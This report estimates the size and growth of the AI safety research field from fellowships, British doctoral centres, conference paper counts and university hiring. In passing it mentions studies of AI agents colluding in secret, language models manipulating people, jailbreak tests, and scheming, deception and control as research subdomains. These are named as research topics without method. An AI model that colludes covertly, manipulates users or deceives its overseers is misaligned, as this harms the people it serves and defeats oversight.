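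#### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship

The Cooperative AI Foundation made 16 awards from 177 applications in 2025 and 14 from 240 in 2026. It excludes a good deal of alignment research because it generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person, which is the standard form of the alignment problem. It prefers cases in which several agents have different objectives. One 2026 fellow plans to study how AI agents might coordinate in secret, and another plans to build a test environment with decoy agents that probe for collusion.

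Fellows get budgets from the foundation for conferences and computing, but only a few outstanding applicants also get a stipend, which is up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. In 2026 the stipends went to the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three out of 240. The other fellows need a university, a supervisor's grant or another fellowship to cover their living costs. Annie Ulichney at Berkeley, for instance, has a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation. She would still be a doctoral student without the cooperative AI award, but she would be much harder to find.

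Applicants have to be in a doctoral programme or about to start one, so 240 applications in one year looks like a lot beside an estimate of 150 to 400 safety students in total. At least 21 of the 30 fellows were already doctoral students when the foundation announced them. If the same share applied to all 240 applicants, about 170 of them were. The application is short, though, with a two-page proposal, and some people will have adapted an ordinary project in multi-agent systems to fit. The number of applications is therefore a better guide to how many students would accept funding for this kind of research than to how many already do it.

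#### Why the awards give a minimum

The 93 awards went to at most 88 people, because five members of Open Philanthropy's 2022 class were also Buterin fellows, with the two funders sharing the cost. Many of them have finished their degrees. Zhijing Jin, who held both fellowships, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

The people most likely to be doctoral students in October 2026 are the nine Buterin fellows in classes since 2023, the five governance fellows, and the 21 cooperative AI fellows who were already studying for a doctorate. That makes 35, though a few may have graduated. The total is 51 if we add the nine other cooperative AI fellows, who may have started a doctorate since, and the seven Buterin fellows from 2022 other than Jin.

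Even groups that funders know well have few fellows. Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab has eight FTE in McAleese's table, or seven without Conitzer. Two of its doctoral students, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, won a cooperative AI fellowship in 2025. The lab's research fits the fellowship closely, and the share of fellows is presumably lower in groups where the fit is weaker.

Fellowship numbers are also a poor guide to growth. The four schemes made awards to 14 people in 2022, two in 2023, two in 2024, 21 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 (counting each person once). The number of safety students surely did not change that much. The awards fell because Open Philanthropy's classes stopped, and rose when the Cooperative AI Foundation later started its own scheme. If that foundation skipped a year, they would fall sharply again even if the number of students stayed the same.

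### Doctoral centres in Britain

Britain also funds doctoral students through centres for doctoral training (CDTs), which admit a group of students each year and teach them together before and during their research. Two CDTs specialise in safe AI. They have many more students than the fellowships, but "safe" covers a much wider range of work than alignment.

The older one is at King's College London and Imperial College London. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) describes a plan for about 65 students in five annual cohorts, starting in September 2019. The intake varied. Meroño Peñuela's mailing-list advert offered 12 funded places for September 2022, and the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2023) welcomed 20 students in its fifth cohort. The doctorate lasts four years, so those 20 should be in their final year in October 2026, and most of the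 earlier students should have finished.

The newer centre, SAINTS, is at York. According to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*, it started in September 2024 and aims to admit about 12 students a year, for a total of 60. At that rate, it would have about 36 students in three cohorts by October 2026. The two centres together would then have about 56, slightly more than the highest count from the fellowships.

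Perhaps few of the 56 work on alignment. *Training the next generation of experts in methods of safe and trusted AI*, from the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and reasoning in explicit rules or models that people can check. It defines a system as safe when there is some assurance that it behaves correctly. Work on safety in this sense could include proving that a warehouse robot's software behaves correctly, which needn't address whether the robot's goals differ from its owner's.

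Ten students describe their research on a page of the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, and only one, Matt MacDermott, names AI alignment as an interest. Luke Thorburn comes close, with research on aligning recommender systems with society's interests. Madeleine Waller looks for bias in training data, which is fairness research. Benedikt Brückner verifies neural networks, Lennart Wachowiak studies when a machine should explain itself to its user, and Peter Tisnikar works on robots that adapt to people.

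York's centre takes students from an even wider range of disciplines, including law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences as well as computer science, engineering and mathematics. Its suggested reading includes both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that many alignment researchers know, and a paper on machine learning for treating sepsis.

If the ten students were typical of both centres, about six of the 56 would describe their interest as alignment. Ten people at one centre are a small sample, and a student might do alignment research without using the word in a short biography. Still, a count of all 56 would use something close to ETO's broad definition of AI safety, while the table of professors' groups uses a narrower one, so the two totals shouldn't be added together. They probably also share some students, since a supervisor at Imperial or King's could be on one of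 the faculty lists.

More such students should come from King's College London, whose newer doctoral programme in safe, trusted and responsible AI builds on the older centre, and from York, which expects to admit two more cohorts.

### Short programmes before, during and instead of a doctorate

Many people now do their first safety research in a programme that lasts a few months. MATS, one of the best known, is moving to three programmes a year. Its notice *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers ten weeks of research with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations. Fellows receive $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, and another $8,000 a month for computing. By comparison, a Buterin fellow's stipend of $40,000 a year is about $3,300 a month.

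For some people, MATS is a way into a doctorate. Five of the 30 cooperative AI fellows mention it in their biographies. Jennifer Za Nzambi and Akash Agrawal were doing research there when they won the fellowship, which requires them to enrol in a doctoral programme. Chandler Smith had been through MATS and was working as a research engineer. The other two, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Aashiq Muhamed, were already doctoral students. Muhamed had taken part in MATS twice.

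Other doctoral students use a short programme to try out a subject far from their thesis. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists Adam Dionne, a doctoral student in applied physics at Harvard who models collective behaviour in ants, cells and centipedes. His fellowship project was on safety frameworks for future AI companies. Ben Slater, a doctoral student at Cambridge in the same cohort, studied how language models might use an understanding of people's beliefs to manipulate them.

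A short programme or a master's degree can also replace the doctorate. Coefficient Giving profiles four people who received its career grants, and only one, Cecil Abungu, used the money for a doctorate, on law and AI at Cambridge. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree at University College London and interned at CHAI, where she co-authored a widely used test of jailbreaks. She then joined Britain's AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai and Robi Rahman also moved into research on AI risks without a doctorate, according to their profiles. Funders choose which successes to profile, so these four cases can't show how common each route is. They do show that the number of trained safety researchers can grow without an increase in the number of future professors.

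The programmes also make doctoral students harder to count. McAleese's table lists MATS separately, with 20 FTE, so someone like Muhamed could be counted both there and in a university group. A count based on a list of safety professors would probably miss Dionne. But counting him as a full safety researcher would be wrong if he went back to his work on centipedes in the autumn, because a ten-week programme takes up about 4% of a five-year doctorate.

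## What conference and journal records show

Lists and fellowships mostly record people who applied or whom someone in the safety community already knew. Publication records also include researchers who have no contact with that community. Computer scientists usually send their best work to peer-reviewed conferences, and the three that matter most in machine learning are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Together they accepted nine papers on AI safety in 2019, while ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026.

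These numbers come from the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. The tracker used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety.

| Year | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects | Safety's share |
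|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

If NeurIPS 2026 accepts about as many papers as the other two conferences did on average, and the same share are on safety, the three will have accepted about 1,500 safety papers in 2026.

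Some of this growth comes from the conferences getting bigger. Safety papers doubled between 2024 and 2025, but accepted papers of all kinds rose by 38%, so safety's share of accepted papers rose by 46%. McAleese's counts of technical researchers and FLI's list of professors have grown much more slowly, by 21% to 28% a year. Either the same people are writing many more papers, or most of the new papers come from people who aren't in those counts.

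### What the tracker counts as safety

The language model sorted papers into four classes: AI safety, which the team describes as "frontier & misalignment"; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class is much narrower than ETO's definition, because a paper on biased credit scores would normally go under ethics, and one on chatbots that invent facts under truthfulness.

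It is still wider than alignment. The team also had each safety paper assigned to one of 17 subdomains, which fall into four rough groups (the grouping is arithmetic for this reference):

| Group | Subdomains | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence | Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards | 783 | 34% |
| Alignment in the strict sense | Alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming and deception, agent foundations, control, model organisms | 696 | 30% |
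| Interpretability | Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Everything else | Dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, multi-agent safety, policy and others | 192 | 8% |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. A model organism is a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it. Alignment training accounts for 457 papers, about two thirds of the alignment group.

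The 2019 figure looks too low. Many machine learning researchers were already publishing on adversarial images by then, and the model must have classified most of that work under another topic. A professor who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2025 might therefore appear in the tracker as a new author of safety papers, even though little else about the research had changed.

### Who is behind the new papers

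The team also checked which papers had a connection to the safety community. It searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It then used a language model to classify each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. Of roughly 2,300 papers with full text, about 600 had a connection beyond a passing mention.

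In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tracked organisation or funder behind them. In 2026 the figure was 150 of 954, excluding 45 papers the team couldn't retrieve. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* concludes that the established community publishes more every year, but that most of the growth comes from researchers outside it.

The 2019 share is a poor baseline because it rests on nine papers. One more or one fewer backed paper would have moved it by 11 percentage points. Comparing 2026 with all earlier years combined is more reliable. If about 600 papers had backing and 150 of those are from 2026, then about 450 of the roughly 1,330 earlier papers had backing. The backed share was therefore about a third before 2026 and about a sixth in 2026. The team describes the share as "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild for a fall by half.

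The team calls its count of backed papers a lower bound, because the search can miss a credit deep in an appendix. It estimates that the search missed around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only from 150 to about 167. About 480 of the 2026 papers would need backing for the established community to account for even half of the growth since 2019, and it is hard to believe that the search missed more than two thirds of them.

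The definition of "outside" is the weaker point. It depends on a list of organisations, programmes and funders, so a professor in FLI's community who works in an ordinary computer science department and thanks only the National Science Foundation could well count as an outsider. The list also includes Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, so it could count many people there as insiders even though they have nothing to do with safety. Mila is credited with leading 46 papers, second only to MATS with 48. The team admits that it was lax here and credited Mila with some papers that Mila members had only mentored or co-written.

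Funding from outside the safety field is also more common than funding from within it. Among philanthropic funders of safety work, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten, and the Future of Life Institute in eight. Counting only the people these funders support would miss most people who write safety papers.

Some subjects have become ordinary machine learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety topic. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to RLHF becoming standard practice. Somebody who improves RLHF today may only want a more useful chatbot, but their paper can still appear in the tracker under alignment training.

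*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* fits the tracker's finding about who writes the papers, though it didn't measure affiliations. A former quantitative trader who was new to the field started with about 350 safety papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000. The trader came away thinking that most of the papers were by academics who wanted publications and citations, and that few would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Others will disagree with that judgement of the papers' quality.

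So the team's reading is probably right if "outside" means outside the safety organisations and their funders. These authors may not all be new to the subject, and they may not call themselves safety researchers.

### A count more than twenty times as large

*AI safety*, a page of the Emerging Technology Observatory's Research Almanac, counts 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. It puts these at 21% of the worldwide total, which implies about 56,000 articles in all.

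| Count | Where the team looked | Years | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine learning conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 |
| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Papers linked by citations | 2020–2026 | Nearly 4,000 |
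| ETO | English-language articles and preprints on AI | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

Most of the gap comes from where each team looked. ETO searches journals, preprints and conferences of every standard. An earlier edition of its work, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found that safety made up about 2% of all AI research. The tracker's share for 2019 to 2024 was similar, at 1.9%, but it was drawn from a much smaller pool.

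Isolating the effect of the definition requires keeping the set of papers fixed. Within the tracker, including the whole safety class rather than only alignment in the strict sense multiplies the count by 3.3. Within the twelve conferences, adding ethics papers and mixed papers to the 2,874 multiplies that count by 2.2. If both factors applied to the same papers, the choice of definition could change a total about sevenfold, even with no additional journals searched.

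ETO's definition is even wider in some ways. *How we define AI safety tools* includes explainability, the testing of deployed systems, user training and research on how AI coordinates with people. It excludes most privacy research and, generally, research agendas and papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. That could exclude some theoretical alignment work, so even this very broad count may miss some papers that the narrower counts include.

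The classification is also rough. ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database reports that when other researchers relabelled 256 of the 2,806 hand-labelled articles, their labels matched the originals 75% of the time. In tests, 73.1% of the articles the classifier picked out were about safety, and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles. Correcting a count of 56,000 articles for these two errors, which nearly cancel out, gives about 51,000. However, ETO drew some of the test articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. Among ordinary AI articles, where safety is rare, the classifier probably picks out a larger share of articles wrongly.

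### Where the research is done

After the United States, ETO lists China with 6,772 articles, Germany with 2,588, Britain with 2,471 and India with 2,327. Between 2019 and 2024, output grew by 66% in the United States (about 11% a year), 365% in China (about 36% a year) and 1,481% in India (about 74% a year). India started from a low base, and its articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American ones.

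Carnegie Mellon has the most articles of any university, and Tsinghua, in Beijing, comes second. Tsinghua leads when ETO counts only the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

| Institution | All articles | Most-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 86 |
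| Stanford University | 445 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 87 |

The Technical University of Munich, with 340 articles, is the only European institution in ETO's top ten. Britain has nearly as many articles as Germany, but no British university has as many as 340, so British researchers must be more spread out across institutions.

Each article counts in full for every institution that any of its authors lists, so Carnegie Mellon gets a full article even if only one of ten authors works there. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead divides each article by author share, so an institution with two of the ten authors gets 0.2. That method would lower every figure in the table, and universities that mostly join other people's projects would fall most.

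#### China

Tsinghua is in second place, although nobody there is on any of the three lists of professors, which barely cover China. In ETO's data, Chinese institutions have 57 articles for every 100 from American institutions.

Even that is an undercount, because ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac attributes this limit to Chinese policies that have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. A professor in Beijing who publishes in Chinese journals is therefore missing from the article counts as well as the lists.

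ETO's broad definition may explain part of the contrast with the lists, but a narrower count also shows an active field. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), from the consultancy Concordia AI, reported nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and identified 11 research groups that wrote a large share of them. Eleven groups would usually have at least eleven leaders, although some may work at companies or state laboratories. These figures are from May 2024 and are likely to be low now. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026.

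#### The apparent American decline

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that 40% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had an author at an American organisation. The next edition gave 30% for 2018 to 2023, and the current figure is 21% for 2019 to 2024. Most of this apparent steep decline can't be real.

The American total is about 13,500 articles in the older edition (30% of 45,000) and 11,829 in the newer one. Because the last two periods share five of their six years, a real fall of that size would mean American researchers published far less in 2024 than in 2018, but ETO's own data show their output growing. The fall more likely comes from changes in the data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes new software for matching authors to organisations, which lowered some counts, and the removal of a commercial database, which cut about 7% of all publications.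 Comparing editions therefore doesn't give a reliable growth rate, so growth has to be measured within a single edition.

### From papers to people

A thousand papers could be the work of a few hundred people or several thousand. A typical machine learning paper has several authors, often a doctoral student who did most of the work, some collaborators and the professor who supervised it. The professor may be an author of every paper from the group, while a collaborator might help with one experiment and never work on the subject again.

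*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* identified 9,634 people whose papers in its collection were all about safety. Only 1,233 of them, or 13%, had written two or more. The rest, who had written only one, presumably include students who will write more, company engineers, and professors from other fields who worked on a student's idea.

Conference records also miss people. The three big conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions, so if safety papers do about as well as others, the 999 accepted in 2026 came from roughly 3,300 to 5,000 submissions. Some of those were the same paper sent to more than one conference. Other work never goes to a conference. The tracker has nine papers on AI control, which tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, and 26 on policy and governance, which professors of law or politics would normally publish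 elsewhere. Citation searches also miss work. The database for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability research, and this was discovered only after a reader mentioned the journal.

Within those limits, the tracker's papers allow a rough count of active authors, defined here as people with at least two safety papers at the three conferences since 2019.

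The calculation requires the number of different authors per paper. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found 20,690 authors for 6,442 papers on safety and ethics, or 3.2 per paper. Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026) gives about 25,000 authors for some 6,500 papers on all subjects, or 3.8 per paper. Among the pure safety authors, 13% have two or more papers, compared with 22% of all authors in the twelve-conference study. The remaining percentages in the table are assumptions.

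| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 2,328 |
| Different authors, at 3.2 or 3.8 per paper | 7,450 | 8,850 |
| Active authors, at 13% or 22% | 970 | 1,950 |
| At universities, if 60% or 80% are | 580 | 1,560 |
| Professors, if 20% or 30% of those are | 120 | 470 |
| Doctoral students, if 50% or 60% of those are | 290 | 940 |

The range for professors includes the earlier capture-recapture estimate of about 190. The range for students starts within the earlier range of 150 to 400, but its upper end is more than twice as high. Some of the students counted have already graduated, though probably not most, since three quarters of the papers are from 2025 and 2026. Including graduates raises the student count, but the two-paper rule lowers it by excluding nearly everyone in the first year or two of a doctorate. Professors meet that rule more easily because they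 coauthor papers with several students at once.

The larger difference is that people could be counted in this table without calling their work safety. If authors were spread across the subdomains in the same proportions as papers, counting only alignment in the strict sense would leave 30% of them, or about 35 to 140 professors and 90 to 280 students. The real reduction would be smaller, because someone who works on both jailbreaks and alignment training would still be counted.

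## University hiring since 2022

Computer science departments, nearly all of them American, advertised about a third fewer tenure-track posts for 2026 than for 2024, but the number of AI posts hardly changed. The main counts of adverts and hires have no category for AI safety, so they don't show how many safety researchers got jobs. A rough calculation from the AI posts gives two to seven new safety professors a year.

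### Fewer posts, but as many in AI

Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has counted tenure-track adverts every year for over a decade. The 2024 edition, *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023), covers adverts posted between August and mid-November 2023. He found 423 institutions hiring, 396 of them in the United States. He left out adverts for lecturers, research staff and heads of department, as well as any department that doesn't house computer science.

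Wills's total of 879 posts (his abstract gives 865) rests partly on an assumption. A fifth of the institutions advertised "multiple" posts without giving a number. Wills counted four posts for each of these institutions if it was among the 100 best-ranked graduate schools and three if it wasn't, because institutions he had surveyed in earlier years typically meant about that many. About 290 of the 879 posts, or a third, come from this rule.

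The 2026 figures come from a weaker source, *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the job board Academic Jobs. The article doesn't name the study behind the figures, but they very likely come from Wills's series, because it uses his category names and the 33% fall it reports since 2024 matches his count of 879.

| Posts starting in | Institutions | Tenure-track posts | Share in AI | Posts in AI (arithmetic) |
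|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 437 | Close to 1,000 | 18% | About 180 |
| 2024 | 423 | 879 | 21% | About 185 |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | About 170 |

"AI" here includes machine learning and data mining. The last column assumes that departments that didn't name a subject hire across subjects in the same proportions as those that did.

AI's share of posts rose by more than half in three years, mainly because departments cut posts in other subjects. Between 2024 and 2026, posts outside AI fell by about 40% and posts in AI by about 8%. Academic Jobs describes nearly half of the 2026 posts as AI-related, but this is true only if cybersecurity, which accounts for another 21% of posts, counts as AI.

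The trend also depends on the starting year. In the edition for 2022, Wills found 400 institutions hiring, 70% more than a year earlier, when the pandemic had held back searches. That implies about 235 institutions for 2021, so even the poor market of 2026 was better. People who finished doctorates in 2022 or 2023 entered an unusually good market, with nearly 1,000 posts in the 2023 edition (Wills, 2022).

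Not all of these posts would add to the number of people who can train alignment researchers. In the 2024 edition, 538 of the 879 posts were at institutions that award doctorates in computer science. At the rest, the highest computing degree is a bachelor's or a master's, so a professor could do alignment research but would normally have no doctoral students.

### Where safety appears in job adverts

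Wills sorts the subjects named in adverts into 16 areas and lists what each area contains. The AI area for 2024 includes reinforcement learning, large language models, "Responsible AI", and a combined entry for AI ethics, fairness and explainability. Neither AI safety nor alignment appears in any of the 16 areas.

Safety has no entry of its own in Wills's list, which probably means very few departments asked for it in autumn 2023. The list even has entries for the metaverse, generative art and digital artifacts. Wills may have counted a few mentions of safety under responsible AI, but if dozens of departments had asked for it by name, it would surely have had its own entry. Most of the growth in safety papers came later, though, and departments may have changed their adverts since.

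Some later adverts mention safety, usually as one interest among many. In 2025, Johns Hopkins University advertised a general hiring search in AI on the job board of the ACM, a professional association for computer scientists. The search had four tracks, for machine learning systems, AI policy, AI for science, and everything else. The last track supported seven research clusters, one of which was "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems".

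Wills divides a post equally among the subjects its advert names. Dividing a post equally among the four tracks, and then a track's share among the seven clusters, would give the safety cluster 1/28 of a post. Johns Hopkins had made 22 tenure-track hires in AI the year before. Another 22 hires divided this way would give the cluster less than one post. Someone hired in that cluster might also work on collisions between self-driving cars rather than on alignment.

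In practice, a university makes offers to the most impressive candidates rather than dividing its hires this way, so a general search could produce three safety professors or none. Such adverts are also a poor basis for counting, because a department may mention safety and hire someone in computer vision, or hire an alignment researcher without ever having mentioned safety.

A post reserved for safety would be much better evidence, because the department would have chosen the subject before it advertised. A March 2026 copy of AcademicJobsOnline's *Job Listings* shows one post tagged "Security and Trustworthy AI", which is closer to a reserved safety post than the Johns Hopkins advert is. But "trustworthy AI" often covers privacy, fairness and explainability as well as safety, so the tag alone doesn't show that the post is for alignment.

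Other AI posts have a different focus. Boston University's *Faculty Positions* lists three tenured or tenure-track posts for 2026/27: an endowed chair in AI, an assistant professorship in human-centred data science and AI, and another in AI for science and engineering. An alignment researcher could reasonably apply for the first two, but neither job title would show that the person hired works on alignment.

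These examples are far too few to show how common reserved posts are. Some universities may have created such posts since 2022, but neither Wills's areas nor the national hiring figures would show how many there are or who got them.

### Who gets the posts

Departments don't fill every post they advertise. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers doctorate-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada. Its section on professors, *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, reports that departments tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 and filled 303, or 78%. They filled a smaller share of senior posts, with hires for 26 of 46 associate professorships and 31 of 43 full professorships.

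Posts most often went unfilled because candidates turned them down. This was the reason in 45 of 98 responses about unfilled posts of all kinds. In 21, the department had found nobody who met its goals, and in only seven was it leaving the post open for administrative reasons. These figures may understate the effect of hiring freezes, because a department under a freeze may never start a search.

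Many successful searches also add nobody to the profession. Of 218 new assistant professors whose previous position the association recorded, 38% were recent postdocs, 34% came from another university, and 17% had just finished a doctorate. A count of new appointments in alignment therefore overstates growth, because it includes professors who only moved between universities.

Since recent postdocs are the largest group of new hires, new research topics take time to reach the faculty. Many of the students who contributed to the recent surge in safety papers are still studying or have only just become postdocs, so most could not yet have appeared in the 2025 hiring figures.

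In 89 computing departments that reported every year, the total number of assistant, associate and full professors fell by just under 5% in 2025 (own calculation). It was the first year since the series began in 2020 in which all three ranks shrank. The number of assistant professors rose from 915 in 2020 to about 1,180 in 2024, then fell to 1,100 in 2025.

Departments still expected to grow. Those that answered the question had 1,475 assistant professors and expected to have 1,645 a year later, an increase of 11.5%. That forecast looks optimistic, because departments filled about 300 such posts in 2025 and the number of assistant professors still fell, and the adverts for 2026 show a smaller market.

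#### An estimate of safety hires

The figures on adverts and hires give a rough estimate of how many safety researchers become professors each year, assuming that safety researchers get the same share of AI posts as safety papers have of conference papers. That share was 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The low column counts only posts at institutions that award doctorates, using their 2024 share of 61%.

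| Step (arithmetic) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts advertised for 2026 | 171 | 171 |
| At the institutions counted | 104 | 171 |
| Filled, at 78% | 81 | 133 |
| Filled by safety researchers, at 4.2% or 8.3% | 3.4 | 11 |
| Not already professors elsewhere, at 66% | 2.2 | 7.3 |

The estimate leaves out people hired in security, law or philosophy. Including security posts under the same assumptions would raise the high figure from about 7 to about 13. The estimate could also be too high, because safety papers often have authors who work mainly on other subjects, and a hiring committee would not see them as safety candidates.

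The number of AI posts changed little, so the result for 2023 or 2024 would differ mainly because safety's share did. Only 1.5% of the conference papers in 2023 were on safety. On this reasoning, the number of safety hires can grow quickly even in a flat market if more of the good AI candidates work on safety.

### Newcomers on the faculty list

The faculty list of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives a partial check on this estimate. It gained 30 names between April 2024 and November 2026, including 14 assistant professors. Thirteen of the 14 work in the United States or Canada, which comes to about five a year.

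That is within the estimated range, but the list misses many people in the field, including two-thirds of the possible supervisors named by 80,000 Hours. If it also misses two-thirds of new assistant professors in safety, the true number would be about 15 a year, above even the estimate that includes security. Either safety candidates do better on the job market than their share of papers suggests, or some of the 14 were already professors when they joined the list.

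The second explanation is possible, because the list shows when someone became a member, not when they got their job. Members' titles give some idea of who is likely to be new.

| Title in November 2026 | Newcomers | Probable career stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 14 | Mostly appointed since about 2020 |
| Associate professor or professor | 8 | Mostly in a professorial post for several years |
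| University but no title | 3 | Unclear |
| Research, visiting or group-leader post | 5 | Outside the tenure track, or doubtful |

Few people in North America stay assistant professors for more than seven years, so most who still had the title in 2026 probably started in 2020 or later. If the 14 had started at an even rate from 2020 to 2026, ten of them would have started in 2022 or later. The actual number may differ, and anyone who took parental leave or whose profile is out of date could have started before 2020.

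Zhijing Jin, the former safety fellow now at Toronto, is a new hire who already had a connection to the field. Philip Torr and Elad Hazan were already senior when they joined the list, so they can't be new hires in the same sense. The Future of Life Institute lists Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland as an associate professor "from 2025", but that could be the year he was promoted rather than hired.

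Firmly separating new hires from professors who switched topics would require knowing when each of the others first became a professor and what they published before then. At most 14 to 17 of the 30 look like recent first appointments, depending on how the three people with no title are counted. At least eight more were probably already professors when they became known as safety researchers. Those eight may have changed their research or only joined a list.

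Newcomers aren't concentrated at the universities best known for alignment. Ten of the 14 new assistant professors work at universities that had nobody on the Future of Life Institute's list in April 2024, including Brown, Utah, Waterloo and William & Mary, though some of those universities may have had safety researchers who never applied to join. The list's faculty section has the same three people at Berkeley as in 2024, while Carnegie Mellon has gone from one to four.

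### Research money and university budgets

Funders can help a safety professor build a group without creating a new post. One FLI doctoral fellow is worth up to $250,000 to a group in stipend and research expenses over five years, not counting tuition (our calculation). The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, pays for research projects instead, including some by people who are not on any of the three lists of professors.

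Grants for alignment research can increase the number of professors working on alignment faster than hiring can. A university may take a year to advertise a post and choose someone, but a professor who wins a grant can put a student on an alignment project almost immediately. Some of that growth may be temporary, because a professor who joined for one project can return to an earlier subject when the grant ends, while a newly hired alignment specialist will probably look for more money in the same field.

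Philanthropic money isn't always dependable either. The Future of Life Institute has paused applications for its doctoral fellowships, so a professor who joins its list now gets less than one who joined a year earlier. Such a pause is a greater risk for a new assistant professor than for a senior colleague with several grants.

American universities have been cutting their budgets. Academic Jobs, again a weak source, lists Harvard, MIT, Pennsylvania, Yale, Stanford and the University of California among those with hiring freezes in 2025 or 2026. Eight of the 64 people on FLI's faculty list work at one of these universities. A freeze can stop their departments from hiring a second alignment researcher or replacing one who leaves.

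The cuts don't fall equally on every part of a university, and one with a budget crisis may still be hiring in AI. Johns Hopkins laid off 2,222 people after losing $800 million from the American government's foreign aid agency, according to Academic Jobs. In September 2025 the university was also planning to add 150 tenure-track professors as part of an expansion of its engineering school. Boston University closed 120 vacancies but is now recruiting for an endowed chair in AI.

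Across all subjects, the number of tenure-track professors in the United States grew by 7% in 2025, the fastest rise since at least 2016, according to a survey by an association of university personnel officers. Higher Ed Dive, which reported the survey, attributed that year's deep cuts in other staff partly to the Trump administration's disruption of federal research funding. A general decline in professor numbers therefore can't explain the 5% fall in computing, although the two surveys cover different universities.

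Student numbers may explain more of the weak market for 2026. The Computing Research Association reports that new computer science enrolments fell in 2025 by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates. Departments hire professors partly to teach, so a department with fewer students has a weaker case for a new post. The drop in enrolment came too late to explain much of the decline in professors that year, but departments deciding whether to advertise for 2026 would have known about it.

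The drop in doctoral students also affects people who already have posts. A new assistant professor who hoped to recruit two students may now get only one, so the number of alignment students could fall behind the number of alignment professors.

Immigration rules could make both problems worse. About a third of the new assistant professors for whom departments reported residency status in 2025 were not American residents. The association says visa and immigration problems are one likely reason student numbers fell, and a department could lose a chosen candidate to the same problems.

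### Do departments hold the topic against candidates?

Alignment researchers probably have a harder time getting hired than other AI candidates. Computer science committees rely heavily on papers at well-known conferences, where some alignment work, such as research on AI control, rarely appears. Someone whose best ideas are on the AI Alignment Forum may have little work that committee members from other fields know how to judge.

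Outside letters are also hard to get, because FLI's list has only 26 associate or full professors worldwide who could write them. Some will have supervised the candidate or co-written papers with them, and so be less independent. The committee can ask someone in machine learning instead, but that person may not know why the alignment problem matters or whether the candidate has made progress on it.

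Hiring committees may also doubt the work's rigour. Some alignment research concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers can't test its main claims directly. If a candidate argued that a certain kind of training would eventually produce a deceptive system, for instance, a sceptical professor could fairly ask what result would prove the argument wrong. Such doubts should carry less weight against experiments on current models, which other researchers can repeat.

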